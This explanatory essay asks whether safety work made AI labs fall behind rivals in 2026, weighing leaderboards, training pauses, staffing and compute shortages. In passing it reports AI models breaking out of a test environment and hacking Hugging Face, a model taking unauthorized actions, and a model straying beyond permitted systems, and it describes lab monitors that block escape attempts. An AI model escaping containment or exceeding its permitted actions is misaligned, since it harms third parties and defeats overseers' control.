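# Why it is hard to tell whether safety work made an AI lab fall behind

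## What it means for a safety-focused lab to fall behind

AI labs are companies, or parts of companies, that train large AI models. In late 2026 five American firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI) were competing to build the most capable models, which people in the field call the frontier. Labs also do safety work, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, training them to behave as intended and sometimes withholding them from the public. This work takes staff, computers and time that could otherwise go into making models more capable, so when a lab with a reputation for caution falls behind its rivals, many people conclude that caution was the reason.

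Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. The lab was safety-focused.
2. It stalled.
3. It would not have stalled without its safety work.
4. Other cautious labs would fare the same.
5. So caution is uncompetitive.

Anyone can check from public records whether a lab was safety-focused and whether it stalled, once those terms are defined. The third premise, that safety work caused the stall, can't be checked this way because it depends on how the lab would have done without that work, which nobody can observe. Extending the claim to other cautious labs depends on the same unobserved fact. If safety work didn't make this lab fall behind, its case gives no reason to think that safety work will make another lab fall behind.

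### The terms

A safety-focused lab is an AI developer that publicly committed to unusual safety effort or restraint before anyone knew how it would fare. Anthropic qualifies from September 2026 at the latest. Its chief executive recalls that it committed on its own that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

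A stall is a lasting loss of position against rivals on a specified measure, so a single late model doesn't count. For example, a lab has stalled if it drops from first to fourth on an index and is still fourth eighteen months later.

Safety overhead is the staff, compute (capacity for training, testing and running models), time, design options and revenue that a lab gives up for safety, before subtracting the benefits. One example is the time Anthropic gave up by delaying training of its next model until at least January 2027, as reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

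The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same lab if one thing had been different. For example, it could be how Anthropic's 2027 would have gone if that training had started on time.

A confounder affects both how cautious a lab is and how well it does. For example, a rich parent company can pay for both a big safety team and more chips, which makes caution look helpful even if it has no effect.

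A mediator is a factor through which caution affects a lab's results. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. If he is right, recruitment is a mediator, because those people joined as a result of the company's caution.

Confounders and mediators are easy to mix up. A fair comparison of a cautious lab with a less cautious one should hold the parent company's wealth fixed, because it is a confounder. But if caution helped the lab attract better recruits, then recruit quality is a mediator, and holding it fixed too would leave out that benefit and overstate how far the safety work set the lab back.

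When a lab is classified as safety-focused also matters. Suppose six labs are equally careful, but three stall because their chips arrive late. People looking back will find cautious-sounding episodes in the slow labs' histories, such as a postponed launch or a long round of tests, and will remember the fast labs as bold. Caution will then seem perfectly correlated with falling behind, even though it had no effect.

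Labs can also have an interest in the relabelling. In August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding models back, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, considered whether the labs disliked what they were seeing in their newest systems, wanted to rein in spending before going public, or had run out of compute. A lab that had run out of compute would probably rather describe itself as careful than as short of chips. A commitment dated before the trouble began is some protection against such relabelling.

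This protection is incomplete because "unusual" is relative to what rivals do. If every lab pauses now and then, pausing no longer distinguishes a safety-focused lab. Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's practices, and the more they do, the harder it will be to tell safety-focused labs from the rest.

### Slowed, sunk, or partly to blame

People who say that safety work made a lab fall behind may be answering any of three questions: whether safety work slowed the lab at all, whether the lab would have kept its position without it, and what share of the lag it explains.

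The answers can differ within one case. Take an invented lab that trails the leader by twelve weeks, three of which come from extra testing. Safety work slowed this lab, and it explains a quarter of the lag. Whether it was decisive depends on where the line for a stall lies. If a lab counts as stalled when it trails by more than ten weeks, the testing was decisive, since without it the lab would have trailed by nine. If the line is at eight weeks, the lab would have stalled anyway. (The chance that safety work was decisive, given that a cautious lab did stall, goes by the name of the probability of necessity.)

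A lag is harder to divide among its causes when they interact. Suppose the three weeks of testing made the lab miss its slot on a shared computing cluster, and waiting for the next slot added five weeks. Without the testing, the lab would have saved eight weeks. With its own cluster, it would have saved five. Those add up to thirteen weeks, which is more than the whole lag. The five-week wait happened only because of both the testing and the shared cluster, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

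Statements about caution at AI labs usually address only whether the lab lost anything by it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He is a chief executive describing his own company's virtue, so his account deserves some skepticism. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that the company lost something. Anthropic was ahead on several measures when he wrote it, so whatever the company gave up had not been decisive by then.

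### Behind on which measure

Any claim that a lab has stalled needs a named measure, because the labs rank differently on different measures. Several public scoreboards were tracking the five labs in the autumn of 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, giving one 2024 model 130 points and one 2025 model 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Globaia, a site that charts published AI data, has a November reading of this index. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages results from fewer tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that index's results as of mid-November.

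On Arena, users vote on answers from models whose names they cannot see. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published the tallies for 9 to 15 November in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Agents' Last Exam tests multi-step assignments, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's results on it for the flagship the company released on 17 November.

Taking each lab's best model, these were the latest standings going into December 2026:

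| Measure | Date in 2026 | Order of the labs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1 September | Anthropic 162.5, OpenAI 161.7, Google 157.1, xAI 156.2, Meta 155.2 | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, leader only | November | Anthropic 174 | Globaia |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Mid-November | Anthropic 65, ahead of Google | PYMNTS |
| Arena, general | 9–15 November | Google 1526, Meta 1511, Anthropic 1507; no OpenAI or xAI model in the top ten | IT之家 |
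| Arena, web front ends | 9–15 November | Anthropic 1838, Google 1768, OpenAI 1764, Meta 1723; no xAI model in the top ten | IT之家 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 17 November | OpenAI 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic, on OpenAI's figures | IBTimes UK |

Meta is last of the five labs on Epoch's index in September but second on Arena's general board in November. OpenAI beats Anthropic on the test it chose to publicise, but has no model in the top ten on Arena's general board.

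Some of the difference between these rankings comes from timing. Arena lists a new model only after it has gathered enough votes, and Anthropic's place on the general board is based on Claude Opus 5.5, which is older than Claude Fable 5.2, the model that leads elsewhere. OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, two days after the voting week ended. Some of the difference is noise, since Meta and Anthropic are four points apart on the general board and each score has a margin of error of six points either way. The scores on Agents' Last Exam aren't fully comparable either, because OpenAI's covers all 122 tasks and Anthropic's covers 113. The rest of the difference is probably real, because giving answers people like and finishing a long assignment are different abilities.

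Task horizons are no longer a reliable way to rank the leading labs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's task horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. According to Globaia, the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks.

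Caution directly delays releases, and release dates are easy to observe. If a lab finishes a model and then tests it for two more months, the model is missing from every public leaderboard during that time, even though it may be the best in the world. Limiting access to a model has a similar effect. In November, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers, according to PYMNTS. A critic who measures by release dates will therefore find, almost by definition, that safety work set a lab back, even though the lab might not lag at all in what it is able to build.

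Revenue and user numbers depend on price and distribution as well as capability. In the same week, Meta released a model for repetitive tasks at ten cents per million input tokens (fragments of text), a price that could attract many users but bring in little revenue. Google and Meta can also offer a middling model to people who already use their other products, which Anthropic cannot do.

Market value is another measure of a lab's position, and it can rise even when the lab's training schedule slips. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single day's price move can have many causes, however.

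### From index points to weeks

A gap on an index is easier to judge as a length of time. Dividing the gap by the number of points the frontier gains in a year, then multiplying by 52, gives the lag in weeks.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's leading model scored 165. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also gives about seven weeks as the median time a model has stayed on top of the index, with 17 changes of lead since February 2024. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task horizon. If that still held, two points would mean tasks about a third longer.

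The seven-week figure is imprecise. Epoch's 90% intervals for the leading models on 1 September extend about three points either side of their scores. If the errors on two scores were independent, a measured two-point lead could mean anything from a two-point deficit to a six-point lead, or from about eight weeks behind to more than twenty weeks ahead. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because the models share many benchmarks and therefore some of the error, but it would be hard to rule out a tie.

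Epoch's scores also change after publication, because it fits all models jointly and new results can shift old scores. A one-point shift is equivalent to three and a half weeks, and some shifts are larger. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Epoch gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 159 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 161, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By 1 September, Opus 5 was at 161.6 and Fable 5 at 162.5, both ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1. Part of the change for Opus 5 may reflect new test results, since the model had only just come out. Still, the order of the three models changed within weeks, even though none had been replaced by a newer version. Comparing November's 174 with September's 167 is also unsafe, because the two scores come from different editions of the index. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scores 126 in the September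 data and 122 in Globaia's November chart.

The size of a gap in time also depends on the pace used to calculate it. Globaia reports that METR found Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the index, up from about 15 before. At 29 points a year, the same two-point gap is under four weeks. With other labs' models in the data, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4, which would make the gap about five weeks. How soon a trailing lab will reach the leader's present score depends on the trailing lab's own pace, which is usually the one outsiders know least well.

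These doubts matter less for larger gaps. Google's best score on 1 September was 5.4 points below Anthropic's, or about 20 weeks at Epoch's pace. The dates give a similar lag, since OpenAI first passed that score on 5 March and Google reached it on 13 August, 23 weeks later. That is a long lag in a field where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", in Amodei's words as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In August, Siegler asked whether internal politics or a lack of focus had made Google fall behind again. By the middle of November, Google had the top two models on Arena's general board, so on that measure at least, the lag had not lasted long enough to count as a stall.

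## What safety work costs a lab and what it brings in

A lab's lag is measured in weeks, so the effect of the safety work blamed for it should be measured in weeks too. This is hard because safety overhead takes several forms, and most of them don't show up as delays in a schedule. A lab assigns staff to safety and uses compute for testing and monitoring. It may also pause training, hold back finished models, restrict what its own researchers do with them, reject designs it considers risky and turn customers away.

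### Staff and compute

Researchers who work on safeguards have less time to make models more capable. How much this slows the lab depends on who does the work. Extra hires cost money, which the leading labs can raise. Senior people pulled off a training run are much harder to replace. Product engineers fall in between, because moving them delays new features but may not delay the next model.

From April 2026, Anthropic shifted about 150 product engineers to security work, Fortune (2026) reported in September. Its product teams stopped developing new features, and researchers in pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) worked on safeguards and security, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Mathur reports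 in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The dozens already moved came mainly from pretraining, inference (running finished models) and reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that a quarter of production engineering projects there had stopped for a time while the company concentrated on security.

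These are the best figures available, though they are poor. They include the number of people moved or projects stopped, but not how many people were already doing safety work or how long the new ones will stay. A quarter of OpenAI's projects might involve a tenth of its engineers, or half.

Figures for standing staff are weaker still. In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave what she called a rough estimate that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claims that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he gives no number. The two statements may not conflict, since Amodei includes informing the public and Olson was counting jobs.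 Anthropic's announced moves in 2026 come to more than 250 people, enough to fill most of such a flight, but many of them went to security, and it's unclear whether Olson would count those.

It is hard to tell how much of a lab's security spending is a cost of safety. An engineer who stops thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) protects the public from misuse and also protects the company's most valuable asset. A lab with no interest in safety would still pay for much of that work. Only the spending beyond that amount is a cost of safety, and outsiders can't see how much it is.

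It is even harder to tell how much compute safety work uses. Safety tests and monitors compete with training for computing capacity. Fortune describes two monitoring systems. Anthropic's scans a model's actions, blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. OpenAI's alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and triggers an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Such systems use compute continuously, and their false alarms interrupt work. Anthropic also blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, which uses hardly any compute but probably wastes some of its researchers' time.

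OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that development should go slower than it otherwise could because evaluations, monitoring and safety cases take time and resources, as Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular step is safe enough to take. OpenAI prepares one before some of its largest reinforcement learning runs, so a slow safety case can delay the run.

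Even if an outsider learned that a lab spends a tenth of its compute on safety, they couldn't conclude that the lab is a tenth slower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect.

### Pauses, restrictions and refusals

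A pause in training is hard to check from outside the lab. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic's delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause caused almost no delay.

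The best outside evidence is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October. As Tech Trenches quotes it, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that there was some delay. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

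A withheld release is easier to see, at least if the lab has admitted that the model exists. The lab loses sales and user feedback, though its own staff can keep working with the model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

Limits on internal use delay the help a lab gets from its own new model. Labs increasingly use their best model to help build the next one, so a new model speeds up research from the day staff get access to it. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now plans not to use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its researchers may still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Outsiders can't easily tell whether staff follow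 the rule, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety.

A lab's losses from rejecting designs on safety grounds are probably the hardest to observe. According to Mathur, Anthropic assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) before it builds them into training. Brockman explained that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less effective check, because advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. If such models turn out to be cheaper to run or more capable, a lab that insists on readable reasoning will fall a little further behind every month, and outsiders won't know which method it rejected.

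Refusing a customer, by contrast, can make headlines. After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, published by Atlas Daily, an anonymous site relaying Axios, presents this as what happens when one company refuses on ethical grounds and another steps in. Here the cautious lab's loss is also a gain for its rival, so it counts twice in any comparison of the two. Whether it is a cost of safety depends on whether refusing to serve certain military uses counts as safety work, and people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about that.

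Sharing information with outsiders also has drawbacks for a lab. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the need to hide intellectual property makes this access expensive and annoying. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. A rival could learn something useful from them, but nobody could say how many weeks the rival would gain.

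### An older argument for expecting large costs

Long before the pauses of 2026, some researchers expected safety work to delay a leading lab by many months. In July 2017, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, wrote down some reasons this might happen. He later published them as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*.

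Soares imagines a group called DeepAI that has hurried to build a system with general learning and reasoning abilities. If the group were reckless, it could have the system improving itself within a year. He asks what the group might discover that would force it to stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system. His list has 17 lettered entries, among them these:

- The team wants alarms for certain kinds of thought, but the system's thoughts are opaque or scattered across many parts, so engineers must rebuild it before they can even collect the data.
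- The team forbids a topic and cripples the system. Barred from thinking about how to deceive people, it can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions.
- The system's goals turn out to differ from the team's, and the team has no way to point it at the right ones.
- The system is easy to trick or blackmail, and hardening it takes many months.

He compares this to adding a feature to Twitter, which is far harder than adding it to a small clone someone built in an afternoon.

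Any one of the 17 problems on the list would be enough to cause a long delay. Suppose each had a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9^17, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of at least one. The 10% is invented, and the problems are surely not independent, since an opaque system would cause several of them at once. This overlap makes the chance of at least one problem smaller than the calculation suggests, but it also means that a team that hits one should expect others.

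Soares warns against relying on the list's details. He calls the list narrow and says it was obviously written by one person putting down what came to mind that day, but he doesn't think it exaggerates. He thinks the real problem comes earlier, when a team sees signs that its system is dangerous and has no idea how to fix it. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the list, writes in an introductory note that a cautious group would need a lead of more than a year over its rivals.

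Soares's argument gives some reason to expect that fixing safety problems will cause long delays, even before looking at a particular lab, but it contains no data on how often such problems occur. I don't think the weeks-long pauses that labs announced in 2026 are strong evidence against it, because Soares was writing about systems close to running their own improvement, and the delays he describes affect only teams that insist on fixing the root of a problem. He notes that removing symptoms is usually far quicker, and that a team that does so will eventually silence its alarms without making the system safe. So a lab that safety work barely slowed may have had an easy problem, or it may have removed only the symptoms.

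### The delays of 2026

OpenAI's delays began after an accident in July, when its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had slowed one of its own models for that reason before. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February.

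OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both the accident and the Astra results as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold when Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) appeared on 26 August. Another pause followed in September. Anthropic's main delay came later in the autumn, and Amodei says no incident prompted it.

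| Lab | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, summer | Two weeks | Work on securing and monitoring research systems |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, August | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from September | 11 days | Safety and security work |
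| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, November to January | At least six weeks | Other research and product releases |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | The same research with older models, and safety work with the new one |

Both companies describe these delays as significant sacrifices. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They write that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On the same day, Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial".

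Neither OpenAI nor Amodei is a neutral source. The OpenAI post argues that more cautious companies will end up at a competitive disadvantage without shared standards, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If a pause hurts OpenAI, that strengthens the case for making its rivals pause too. Amodei wants legislation that would bind his competitors. Critics complain instead that the sacrifices are too small to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless.

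### From days paused to days lost

A pause rarely sets a lab's progress back by exactly the length of the pause. Suppose a lab's next model needs twelve weeks of pretraining and then eight weeks of further training and tests. The steps have to happen in order, so if pretraining starts six weeks late, the release is six weeks late too. During the delay, researchers keep running small experiments, cleaning data and improving the training recipe, which improves the delayed model. If they find improvements worth four weeks of ordinary progress that would otherwise have had to wait for the following model, the lab is only two weeks behind in what it can build, despite the six-week delay.

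The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the effect of Anthropic's actual delay. In its model, postponing pretraining by six weeks while research continues delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the pause (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. Investors would ask a different question, since a lab could lose two days of progress towards advanced AI and still bring its next product to market six weeks late.

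The 14-day rule looks smaller but may cause more delay, because it applies again to every new frontier model. If Anthropic followed it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland projects a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of that research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. Each day of waiting therefore adds about 2.6 days of delay under a 14-day rule and 2.1 under a 60-day rule.

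Researchers keep working during each wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would come to 84 days if all research stopped each time, more than twice what Gould and Bostock find. Their result and Lifland's both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither is an independent check on the other. Lifland also stresses how uncertain his numbers are for the longer waiting periods.

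A pause can also delay a lab by more than the pause's own length, because staff may leave or the lab may miss its turn on a shared cluster. The amount of work that stops probably matters most. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, so its researchers had less work they could continue than Anthropic's did in November. Eleven days of such a broad pause could plausibly have set a lab back further than six weeks without pretraining, although nobody has published an estimate that would settle it.

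Even a full six-week loss would be hard to detect from outside the lab. Six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error on the leading models' scores. Lifland's two to three days would correspond to about a tenth of a point. If rivals also pause, the lab loses less ground to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the second half of 2026, so the gap between them may have barely changed, while Google, Meta and xAI could have gained on both.

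### Held back for safety or unfit for sale

All of this assumes that a delay for safety can be recognised as one, which can be difficult. For example, OpenAI decided in September to shelve the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the systems and actions that its user had permitted.

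By contrast, OpenAI slowed the original Astra in August because it might be too good at hacking. Many customers would have liked that model as it was, so holding it back was restraint. Delaying a model that strays outside its instructions is harder to classify, because the same fault can hurt the customer or someone else. If a customer asks it to fix one file and it rewrites ten, they will want their money back, and any software company would delay a product like that. But if it does the job perfectly and breaks into a stranger's server along the way, the harm falls on the stranger, and the customer may never notice.

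One way to separate safety overhead from ordinary commercial work is to ask what a lab that cared only about its customers and its legal bills would have done. Suppose a lab delays a model because it strays on one task in 500. If customers would have tolerated one in 100, the commercial lab would have released the model, so the whole delay is safety overhead. If customers would have accepted no more than one in 1,000, the commercial lab would have delayed it too, and only the extra work needed to meet a stricter safety standard counts. Outsiders don't know how often the model strayed or what customers would have tolerated.

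Release dates can at least put a limit on the delay. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a gap of between 17 and 47 days, depending on the planned day. People can count the whole gap as safety overhead or as ordinary quality control, depending on whether they want to blame caution or defend it.

Researchers also measure the "alignment tax" of safety work on single models, which is the capability a model loses when its developer trains it to behave as intended. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave a well-known early example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). After they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, it did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

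A loss like that is weak evidence of a company's position. It is measured by comparing two versions of one model, so it leaves out every pause, reassigned engineer and refused customer. It can also suggest commercial harm where there was a gain. In the same study, people preferred the answers of an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A more intelligent model can also fail to win users from a rival. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and Mowshowitz still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

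### What caution brings in

Amodei stresses recruitment more than any other benefit. When people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he's right, Anthropic's hiring advantage shrinks as rivals adopt the practice, which he wants them to do.

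Mowshowitz doubts that the candidates' stated reasons are very informative. Anthropic hires partly for cultural fit, so people who want a job there have a motive to praise its principles, whatever attracted them. Better evidence would come from comparing the choices of people with similar offers from two labs, before and after one lab adopted a new safety practice, but that information is mostly available only to the labs.

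There is less evidence about customers. Amodei says only that a similar dynamic sometimes exists for them. A bank or hospital might well pay more for a model that stays within its instructions, but the accounts wouldn't show that this was the reason for the sale, whereas the quarrel with the Defense Department was public. Anyone who counts visible cases will therefore find more customers lost through caution than won by it.

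Investors may also reward caution, but the rise in Anthropic's shares on the day it announced the training delay is weak evidence of this. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy it.

Security work has a more direct return. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted clusters that make its weights and methods harder to steal. Most of those issues may have been trivial. But a lab can quickly lose its lead if its best model is stolen, and preventing that could be worth many weeks of delay.

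Holding back a release can also protect a lead, because followers learn from the models they can see. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, followers would lose roughly six months of newer models to learn from, and the real gap might hold or even widen. Delaying releases helps much less against a rival like Google, which can advance the frontier on its own.

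Safety work can also save time by preventing accidents that would delay a lab longer than the work itself does. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer followed the attack on Hugging Face. If better containment in the spring would have prevented the attack, OpenAI lost those two weeks through too little caution, even though a simple count would include them as safety overhead because OpenAI stopped training to make its systems safer. Anthropic's six weeks, which by Amodei's account followed no incident, are easier to classify as overhead, unless they prevented an accident that nobody will hear about.

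## Compute, talent, strategy and funding as rival explanations

Labs also fall behind for reasons unrelated to safety. A lab may run short of compute, lose important staff, bet on the wrong kind of model or fail to raise enough money. Such problems can delay a model by months. In 2026 they delayed the flagship models of Google and xAI, neither of which is known mainly for caution.

### Two late flagships

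On 19 May 2026, Google promised its next top model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for the following month. It still hadn't been released in mid-July, when Southern (2026) relayed in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* that the delay was partly due to weak coding. Google later dropped the model and announced a larger one, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Google's chief AI architect announced general access on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

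Customers who expected a flagship in June therefore waited 15 to 19 weeks longer, depending on the day they expected it. That is at least two and a half times Anthropic's six-week delay. The two delays aren't quite alike, since Google released a different model and Anthropic's delay applies to the start of training.

The safety work Google has made public can explain only a small part of its delay. Before opening Argon to everyone, Google gave it to selected cybersecurity partners and took part in a voluntary government programme for access to unreleased models. General access came 13 days after the announcement, so even if safety work took up all of that time, at least three months of delay would remain. Google may have done other safety work earlier without announcing it, but the employees who explained the delay to reporters talked about coding, morale and bureaucracy.

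xAI had planned to launch Grok 5 at the end of 2025, according to R&D World. In June 2026 the model still had no release date, as the Swedish news site Omni noted in Omni's *Källor*. By then it was more than five months late.

Most of what outsiders know about both delays comes from Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeat its reporting, so ten articles giving the same reason may amount to one piece of evidence. Bloomberg relied largely on current and former employees, and former employees may have grievances. Still, the delays are well documented, and they show that a lab can be several months late without being unusually cautious. A similar delay at a cautious lab is therefore not in itself evidence that caution caused it.

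### Compute

A lab with too few chips has to train a smaller model or train for longer. It also runs fewer of the small experiments researchers use to decide how to train the big model. Serving customers takes up the same chips, so a popular product can delay its successor. A shortage tends to show up as outages, usage limits, cancelled side projects and hurried deals for more capacity.

Google has been short of AI chips even though it makes its own, called TPUs, and rents them to other companies, including Anthropic and Meta. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* described researchers who had left because they couldn't get enough computing power. Google's search business, cloud customers and AI lab all needed the same chips. Google Cloud's backlog of contracted work had nearly doubled in a quarter to more than $460 billion,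 and chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that the company was "compute constrained in the near term".

One of the researchers, Andrew Dai, noticed in the summer of 2025 that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He decided he would never get the compute to work on the problem at Google, so he left and founded a startup, Elorian, to work on it. Anna Goldie says Google offered her more compute if she would stay. She left anyway to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, where she says she has found about as much compute as Google offered. Dai also recalls that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about a quarter because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

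In these cases a shortage of compute led to a loss of talent. An analyst could attribute Google's problem to talent by counting resignations or to compute by looking at chip allocation, but adding the two effects would count the same loss twice.

It's less clear that the shortage slowed Gemini. Google paused side projects to protect its main models, and Dai's work on images would not have fixed the coding weakness that held up Gemini 3.5 Pro. The departure of Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on Gemini, is more relevant. He thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the refinement of a model after pretraining, and he believed reinforcement learning would be the next frontier. He left in 2024 with a colleague, Misha Laskin, to found ReflectionAI. Fortune (2026) later reported that Google had spent months investing in coding and reinforcement learning. Antonoglou seems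 to have been right about the direction, though a founder has an interest in describing his old employer as slow to see it.

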